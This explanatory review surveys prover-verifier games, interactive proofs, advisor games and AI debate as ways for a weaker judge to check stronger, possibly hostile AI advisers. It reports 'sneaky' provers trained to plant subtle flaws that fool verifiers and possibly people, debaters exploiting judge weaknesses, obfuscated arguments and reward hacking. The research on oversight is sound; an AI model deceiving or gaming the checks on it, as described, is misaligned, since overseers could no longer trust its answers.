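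If the verifier commits to a rule before the prover moves and before seeing the question, it does best with a complete and sound rule, because the prover will respond by proving whatever it can. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria are then exactly the complete and sound pairs of strategies, provided the verifier can carry out such a rule. If both players choose at the same time, these pairs are still equilibria, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message, as in the babbling equilibrium of cheap talk.

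A verifier can be accurate during training without being sound, because it may have learned to spot some quirk in the prover's messages that reveals whether a claim is true. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, then used a powerful optimiser to search directly for messages that would fool the verifier. In the task with the plus, the verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier trained only with a helpful prover rejected no false claims in either test.

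### One model in two roles

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They studied legibility, which is how easily a reader can check a solution. When they trained a model only to answer school maths problems correctly, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

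They then gave a single model two roles, each used half the time. For the helpful role, they told it to write a clear and detailed solution. For the "sneaky" role, they also told it that it was in a dishonest mode and should include a subtle flaw that would change the answer, without pointing it out. A much smaller model, the verifier, read the solution and scored how likely it was to be correct.

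For a given problem, let h and s be the solutions that the model writes in its helpful and sneaky roles. For any solution z, let c(z) be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and let v(z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The verifier tries to minimise

½ E[ℓ(v(h), c(h))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(s), c(s))],

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a loss that is smallest when the score matches the truth. The prover tries to maximise

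½ E[r(v(h), c(h))] + ½ E[r(v(s), 1 − c(s))].

The second input to r is the role-alignment indicator, which is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role. A right answer fits the helpful role, and a wrong answer fits the sneaky role. Any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any that does not, and among those that fit, a more convincing solution must get a higher reward. A sneaky prover therefore gets less reward for a convincing right answer than for an unconvincing wrong one.

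Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first and the prover can use any strategy, the equilibria again correspond to completeness and soundness. Neural networks do not meet these assumptions, so the researchers approximated an equilibrium in rounds:

1. They trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong.
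2. They trained the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, using the new verifier's scores.
3. They added the prover's solutions to the verifier's examples and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Only the solutions carried over, so each new verifier trained on tricks that had fooled an earlier one. The problems came from GSM, a collection of school maths problems, and from ChatGPT, which generated 100,000 more. Half of the problems were used to train the verifier and the other half to train the prover. Both models were from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

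### Learning to recognise the writer

The reward that worked best departed from the theory. For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution below the average earned −1, whether its answer was right or wrong. A solution above the average earned its adjusted score if its answer fitted the role and lost that amount if it did not. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with adjusted scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first has a wrong answer and the second has the right one, the first earns 2 and the second earns −1. The other two earn −1 each.

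Another reward followed the theory more closely. Solutions that fitted their role received the verifier's score, and all others received a fixed penalty. With this reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising style instead of checking the maths. They trained a small classifier to guess which role had written a solution, and its results support this explanation. Under the reward closer to the theory, it could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the better reward, it did so almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but no better than chance in the last.

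Helpful and hostile provers had become distinguishable, but only by habits that a hostile prover could drop with little loss. It could then easily fool a verifier that relied on those habits.

### How the verifier and the prover changed

Under the better reward, the sneaky prover generally needed more training in each round before its wrong solutions convinced the verifier. Its first attempts were crude. Asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% are sold, it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". By the third round, it made a single error when calculating how many gallons of paint are needed for 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four gallons instead of three.

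Kirchner and colleagues also ran the test that the chess design would need, freezing each verifier and training new sneaky provers against it with three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the initial one. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks still succeeded until round 4.

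The method failed when the verifier was much smaller than the prover and when it was the same size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues note that poor training settings could also explain both failures. The failure with the smallest verifier matters more for the oracle problem, because an oracle is far more capable than its learner.

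### The test with people

The researchers next gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that, for the model trained only for right answers, people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of the game. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths but solved fewer problems.

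This is good evidence about legibility but weak evidence about deception. All the solutions from the game in this test came from the helpful role, so the wrong ones were honest mistakes. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, as it would if the flaws were getting subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If subtler flaws did cause the decline, the training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

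The experiment is more than two years old, and its models are much less capable than current ones. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the accuracy lost by making answers legible, or to replace the single written solution with an exchange of questions.

### The cost of a legible answer

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, but OpenAI reports that it improved only half as much as the model trained solely for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Together, these figures would put the starting model near 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

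Part of the loss may arise because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn the working into a clear proof. They thought this could also remove pressure on the first model to make its working look good, which might teach it to hide its intentions there.

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver only to get right answers, then froze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and argue for it convincingly. The sneaky translator has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and is given the right one so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' solutions.

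Kim and Lee prove that, if the verifier commits first, the three strategies form an equilibrium exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer. Second, the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could write.

When the solver gives a wrong answer, the faithful translator has to defend that answer, so both translators are trying to fool the verifier. The reward in the experiments reduced this problem by penalising the faithful translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing.

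For the experiments, Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, and 16,000 school maths problems. They then measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

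The faithful translator lost almost no accuracy. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is unsurprising because copying a final answer is easy. Whether its translations were easier to check is less clear. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had to write a proof without first reasoning through the problem.

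### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. A weak verifier can check much harder claims if it can also ask unpredictable questions. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind woman that two balls have different colours. The woman hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they are identical, the friend has to guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

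Such an exchange is called an interactive proof. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study how neural networks could learn one. Their definitions allow for errors. Completeness requires that, with the intended prover, the verifier accepts each true claim with probability at least 1 − ε₁. Soundness requires that it rejects each false claim with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whatever the prover does. The proof system is valid if ε₁ + ε₂ is less than 1. In the example with the balls, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 1/1,024.

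Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, where a valid proof system exists, the approximate equilibria of their game are exactly the valid systems. This result requires that the verifier commit first and that the players' losses depend on the claims it handles worst, not on its average performance. They also show that the earlier equivalence proved by Anil and colleagues can fail without restrictions such as a prover that never randomises.

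Ordinary training minimises a verifier's average error, but a low average may not protect against a hostile adviser. If the verifier is wrong about 1% of claims, a hostile adviser that can choose its claims will choose from that 1%. As one remedy, Hammond and Adam-Day describe adding a player that searches for the claims on which the verifier does worst. For some sufficiently regular problems, minimising average error may be enough.

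A verifier can also question two provers who cannot talk to each other during the exchange. In theory, this lets it check a still larger class of claims. The equilibrium theorem also holds in this setting, with an adjustment for provers who coordinate their answers in advance.

In one test, the verifier had to say whether two networks of about ten points had the same structure. It learned to do this almost perfectly when it could question one prover. A good method is to pick a point in one network and ask for its counterpart in the other. The verifier did not improve when it could only receive a single message, because it could not ask anything. It did not improve with two provers either, even though that setup is stronger in theory, apparently because the method was harder to learn.

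Hammond and Adam-Day also tested the protocols on Python programs. They took pairs of correct solutions to coding problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into one solution in each pair, usually by changing only a few characters. GPT-4o served as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Letting the verifier question one or two provers raised its accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone, the largest improvement of any protocol. The number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts was also lowest with two provers.

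Some of this advantage came from how the lone verifier was trained. The training kept only examples the verifier had judged correctly, and because it accepted few programs to begin with, it came to accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this, the lone verifier's accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. They also warn that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could be used to manipulate people.

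### A person as the verifier

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a fallible person as the verifier. Suppose a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for the claim to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If at least one of the J requirements fails, this check, if done correctly, exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says.

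Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, here 1 − 1/J. Let k be the lowest probability that the person executes the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

b = 1 − k × (1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by b after each passed check. If a check fails, the value drops to zero and the person rejects the claim immediately. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, for example 1/20. For a false claim, the value does not grow on average, because the chance of dropping to zero offsets the gains from passing. A value that starts at 1 and does not grow on average reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so the limit holds whatever strategy the model uses.

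Each further check also adds a chance that a true claim will fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the person may misread the right one. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the person checks correctly 98% of the time, a true claim survives ten checks with probability at least 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

Random checks do not always save work. With ten requirements and a perfect checker, b is 0.9, and the organiser needs 29 passed checks to reach an evidence value of 20. Checking all ten requirements once would be quicker and conclusive. Random checks are more useful when each has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. It catches a wrong product at least half the time.

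Zhang and colleagues compare this test with multiplying the matrices directly. They require at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a true one. They assume a person multiplies the matrices correctly 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five random checks with the same total effort lower that maximum to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time, which meets both targets. But these figures depend on assumptions about mental load, and direct multiplication would also meet both targets if its load were half as large as assumed.

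Zhang and colleagues tested a related exchange only in simulations, where a second language model acted as the verifier on difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. In two other tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend.

### What a chess player would still lack

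A check with a guaranteed error rate would be valuable to a suspicious chess player. If it approved 90% of a friendly oracle's suggestions and at most 5% of a hostile one's, the player should follow approved suggestions whenever the prior probability that the oracle is friendly is above 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. But for most chess moves, there is no short list of requirements the player could sample from, and no random test that exposes a bad move with a known probability.

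A trained verifier could replace such a check, but Kirchner and colleagues could train theirs only because they knew the right answer to every problem. A strong chess program could supply similar labels for many positions, but nobody could supply them for questions that only the oracle can answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on problems with known answers and hoping that legibility carries over to other problems, but they did not test whether it does.

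Their verifier also evaluates the answer, not the adviser's aims. It scores each solution separately, so a hostile prover cannot build up trust and then betray it. But a correct answer can still be bad advice. A chess move may be sound by a computer's standards but lead to a position this particular player will misplay. A hostile medical adviser could recommend a treatment that works but leave out a safer one, and a verifier that checked only whether the treatment worked would accept the recommendation.

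The training also gave the helpful and sneaky roles equal odds, so it does not show how rare friendly advice must become before a learner should ignore it. The verifier is protected only against provers like those it was trained against. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they tested it with a few attacks of limited length. Their main verifier needed several rounds of examples before it resisted even these. An oracle far more capable than any earlier model could use tricks that appeared in none of the verifier's training rounds.

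## Does it help to hear opposed advisers side by side?

A car buyer who cannot judge a mechanic's report can pay a second mechanic to look for mistakes in it. The second mechanic may find a fault that the buyer would have missed, or may invent one in a sound car. Hiring the second mechanic helps only if the buyer can tell which mechanic to believe.

Paul Christiano's *Advisor games* turns this situation into a test for machine learning systems. A friendly and a hostile adviser each propose a decision, such as a diagnosis for a patient. The advisers can criticise each other's proposals, and a human judge can question both. The judge must then accept one of the two decisions without knowing which adviser is which. A solution is an algorithm for the friendly adviser and a procedure for the judge that together give good results however the hostile adviser behaves. Deception Chess, an experiment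 in which three advisers disagree about a player's move, has a similar form.

One of the judge's two proposals always comes from a friend, whereas the player in the original chess problem may have only a hostile oracle to listen to. Suppose the judge picks the friend's proposal with probability c. With the earlier symbols for the payoffs from friendly advice (g), hostile advice (b) and acting alone (d), she does better than acting alone when c > (d − b) / (g − b). This is the same threshold as for a single adviser, except that c, which measures her skill at telling the advisers apart, replaces the prior probability that the adviser is friendly. A chess player who picked the friendly oracle in 70% of games, and followed the chosen oracle throughout each game, would win 70% of games instead of 50%.

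Christiano designed the game to give the word "understandable" a precise meaning. Under his definition, an image-recognition program is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its answer is correct. The judge must be unable to do the task alone; otherwise she could ignore both advisers.

### Trusting the algorithm instead of the adviser

Christiano found a strategy that wins the game but defeats its purpose. The friendly adviser runs an effective algorithm that the judge also knows, and proposes whatever it outputs. When the advisers disagree, the judge ignores the merits of their proposals and only finds out which adviser ran the algorithm.

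This is quick even for a long computation. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,024 steps, and both advisers claim to have run it but report different outputs. The judge asks each for the state of the computer's memory after step 512. If the two reports match, the disagreement began in the second half. If they differ, it began in the first half. She then repeats the question for the middle of that half. If the hostile adviser's account first departs from the true computation at step 700, the search goes like this:

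| Comparison | Memory state compared | Do the advisers agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | After step 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | After step 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | After step 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | After step 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | After step 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | After step 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
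| 8 | After step 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | After step 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | After step 699 | Yes | 700 |

The judge carries out step 700 herself and sees which adviser is right. A computation of a million steps would need only 20 comparisons. To stop the advisers from changing their accounts during the search, Christiano has them commit to their memory states with Merkle trees, which condense a large amount of data into a short code. An adviser can later reveal one piece and prove that it matches the code, so the judge never has to read the whole memory.

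The search exposes any adviser that lies about the algorithm's output, but the judge learns nothing from it about why the decision is good. A chess player could use it to confirm that a move came from a particular program without understanding the move. If that program had a hidden flaw, the player would still follow its advice and lose. The strategy removes the need to trust whoever runs the algorithm, but the judge must still trust the algorithm itself, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

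He considered four repairs. The first would limit advisers' training records and the time they have to rerun the training, so that they could not prove they had followed an agreed training method and would have to justify the decision itself. The second would keep the judge ignorant of the friendly adviser's algorithm and of how well different algorithms perform. The third would require a simple judging procedure that works for many tasks. The fourth would leave the rules unchanged, but researchers would inspect each solution and reject any that amounts to trusting the algorithm.

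Christiano found none of these repairs very satisfactory, and he doubted it was worth choosing one before anyone had an algorithm that might satisfy it. The repairs give up the exact rules of the original game. It is unclear how simple the procedure must be, or how little the judge may know. Inspection requires someone to recognise real understanding, which the game was supposed to define.

A solution also proves little if the hostile adviser is weaker than the friendly one. A team that built the most eloquent adviser could appear to solve the game by telling the judge to believe whoever speaks better. Christiano therefore wants the people who build the hostile adviser to have all the information that went into the friendly one. This would also expose secret signals, such as the passwords that a learner and a friendly oracle could develop in self-play.

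Testing the advisers on past cases has the same weakness. A hostile adviser can supply a model that does well on those cases but is designed to fail on new ones. The judge could penalise complicated models, since designing a model to fail this way probably makes it more complicated. But this penalty stops working if the hostile adviser finds a model that is even slightly simpler, or more accurate on the past cases, than the friendly adviser's.

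### Rewarding whoever wins the argument

Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, a post from the same series, describes a simpler arrangement. A user asks one expert for a recommendation, asks another to argue against it, and rewards whichever is more persuasive. The experts don't need to care about the user or the truth, because the user controls their incentives, much as developers control what an AI system is rewarded for in training.

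In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed this idea into a zero-sum game for self-play. Two AI systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

Neither debater has a fixed type. Each gains only by winning and will tell the truth if that is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training should push both debaters toward honesty, and people could then use the trained systems' answers without holding a debate each time.

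In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate whether the judge should go on holiday to Alaska, Alice's choice, or Bali, Bob's. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument rather than every consideration about beaches and weather. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, this line is evidence about how all the others would have ended.

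### How two debaters extend a judge's reach

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They model the judge as a fast procedure. Working alone, the judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve, a class known as P. With one adviser who supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class whose answers are quick to check, such as whether a sudoku has a solution.

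With two debaters, Alice presents a statement x and Bob replies with y. Alice can win a debate about a question q if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where 1 means that the judge sides with Alice. Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every" and may let the judge settle harder questions. If the number of replies can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it took exponentially long.

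One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 97 below 512 and 76 above. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75 and points to that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way. After ten splits, she is committed to a false claim about a single number, for example that 1,003 is prime. The judge checks this number, finds that it is 17 × 59, and rules against Alice.

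The same halving spoiled advisor games, where it established only that an adviser had run a given algorithm. Here it tests the answer itself, because the judge knows what a prime is and can check whether a number is prime.

The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may not be this reliable, because people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A debater who opens with a popular falsehood might be impossible to beat.

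### The first image experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole image then debated, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each. They could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge picked whichever claimed digit fitted the pixels better, and its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

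These figures overstate what the debaters' choice of pixels added. The judge chose among ten digits when working alone but between only two in the debate, where guessing would be right half the time. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. The judge was then right 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so debate still helped, but by 15 and 11.5 percentage points instead of 29.5 and 37. The true gain probably lies in between, because this version also lets the liar change its story during the game.

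Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed during these debates because training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Prover-verifier training, by contrast, uses correct answers.

### One adviser or two

To measure what an opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy. In the usual version of consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy therefore resembles the chess problem with a prior of 0.5. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right half the time.

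In most of the early experiments, the advisers could read a story that the judge could not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about such stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) held longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

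A debater in these experiments can win by showing the judge the decisive passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the advisers were more capable than the judge but had no extra information. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

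The visible tasks are closer to chess. In chess, the oracles have no hidden passage to quote, and a friendly oracle has to make the result of a long calculation checkable.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied such tasks with newer models. A "proposer" solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of the model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids.

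They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that received it. Because both verdicts count equally, a judge cannot do well by approving nearly everything. The table shows how many points the critic added to this score and the share of problems each model could solve by itself.

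| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results. Among the programming pairs, the critic helped where the gap was 8.5 points and made no difference where it was 13.2. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for improvement. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections, not just summarise them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved and failed in the other two. They acknowledge that, with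 only five pairs, this is a hypothesis that fits the data. The pairs that improved were also the most capable.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic could point to a test input on which the program failed, or to an example grid that the proposed rule did not fit. A single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

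In the two pairs that did not improve, judges checked the solution much less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This is a risk for a learner who distrusts its advisers, because hearing another opinion can replace the learner's own checks without adding anything reliable.

The experiment also did not test hostile advisers. The proposer argued for a solution it had produced itself, so its errors were unintentional, and the critic was free to agree. A hostile critic could find the same flaws and not report them, or raise false objections to a correct program. Even if the critic classified solutions better than the judge, that would then give no assurance that it helped. Judges who checked every objection would still have some protection, because they could see whether a test input breaks the program.

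### Human judges with beliefs of their own

Advisers can exploit the views people often already hold on a question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Their judgements correlated with the truth at 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after a consultancy. Consultants who agreed with a judge tended to strengthen the judge's belief whether or not it was true. Debate helped judges with mainstream views most, while sceptics mainly became less overconfident.

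*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposed statements, one true and one false, in three turns of at most 100 words. The human judges, who numbered 507 across all the experiments, were not experts in these subjects. The researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

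The accuracy of judges who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This is evidence that debate helps people correct themselves, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and if those were the sizes, the final gap is only a little more than one standard error. Even after reading a debate, judges were not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

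Carro and colleagues tested whether a corrected belief carried over to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they count as transfer, but the change was not statistically significant. Combining several people's judgements helped more. With votes weighted by confidence or a similar measure, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debates did not reliably help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so there were few errors for a debate to correct and many right answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could overturn. When similar model judges deliberated as a group, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer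 corrected it. The opposite happened in more diverse groups.

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win. Studies that did train debaters show both the advantages and the risks of self-play. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on mathematics problems by training with a weaker model as judge, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reported that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

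The gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other kinds of oversight game. For a given gap, debate succeeded most often, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger. On that trend, oversight is least likely to succeed when an oracle is far more capable than the learner.

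### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could always name the half that contained the lie, because he could count the primes himself. Other arguments don't allow this. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Bob may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails, and Alice may not know either. If he has to guess a single step to attack, he picks a sound one 99 times out of 100, and the judge then sees Alice defend it successfully.

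Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It contradicts the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, since Alice only has to assemble the argument while Bob has to search it for the flaw. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need them. In chess, a hostile oracle might defend a losing move with a mass of variations, and a friendly oracle that suspected the move was bad might be unable to show the player where the defence fails.

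Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) responded with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so it does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that the judge can assess directly.

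In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, and she cannot do that reliably without knowing where the flaw is. If the steps can fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

An honest prover can run into the same difficulty. If all 100 steps are true but the estimator gives each 99%, the conclusion again looks doubtful, and correcting any one estimate barely changes the conclusion's probability. The guarantee therefore assumes that the true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion still looks likely despite small errors in the estimates. An argument that rests on three steps at 99% each would still have a 97% chance of holding. It is unknown how many important questions have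 stable arguments. The honest debater also needs about as much computing power as its opponent.

Even then, someone has to train debaters that play this way. Buhl and colleagues' (2025) safety case for debate also assumes that training converges and explores enough strategies. Elasky and colleagues did not test any of these theoretical protocols, and their finding that rebuttals add little comes from tasks where one concrete objection is often enough.

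### Comparing two chatbots

Judges sometimes compare two answers without hearing the advisers argue. Developers routinely train chatbots this way, by asking people which of two replies is better and rewarding the winner. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses when such a comparison gives a well-informed chatbot a reason to tell the truth.

In their basic model, the right answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the answer, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. Both state a number at the same time, and the judge picks the speaker she thinks is the expert. Each speaker wants only to be picked. The judge also has a hint of her own, which differs from the right answer by at most a known amount e.

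Suppose e is 0.5, the right answer is 0.6 and the judge's hint is 0.3. She knows the answer lies between −0.2 and 0.8. If the quack says −0.7, she can rule him out. If he says 0.1, both answers are possible and she cannot tell which adviser is the expert.

If the judge tossed a coin whenever both answers fitted her hint, the quack would choose answers near the middle of the range. An answer of 0 fits her hint half the time, and an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time. Hörner and Onuchic show that she can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer when both fit. Under one such rule, the probability that she picks it rises from 50% when both answers are at 0 to 83% when one is at the end of the range. The quack then does equally well with any answer and can spread his guesses evenly, and the expert does best by telling the truth. The rule leaves the judge no worse off, because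 she applies it only when the two speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

She then picks the expert with probability 1 − e/2 + e²/6, which is about 95% when e is 0.1, 79% when e is 0.5, and 67% when e is 1. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement can do better in their model. Even a longer debate between the speakers would not help, because they can only make claims and have no evidence, such as pixels or prime numbers, that the judge could check.

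This cheap-talk game has an honest equilibrium, but it also has a babbling one, in which the advisers' messages carry no information. Human raters would also have to prefer the less expected of two plausible answers, but in practice they may prefer the one that matches what they already believe.

The judge's existing opinion of the speakers also changes the result. When e is 0.5 and she thinks one speaker is 60% likely to be the expert, that speaker avoids extreme answers if he is actually the quack, staying between about −0.67 and 0.67. Hörner and Onuchic predict that a chatbot with a good reputation but no access to the facts will make safer, more agreeable errors than a less trusted one. The expert still tells the truth when the judge trusts one speaker more than the other. He also does so in a version where both speakers have partial information and the quack's is a less accurate copy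 of the expert's.

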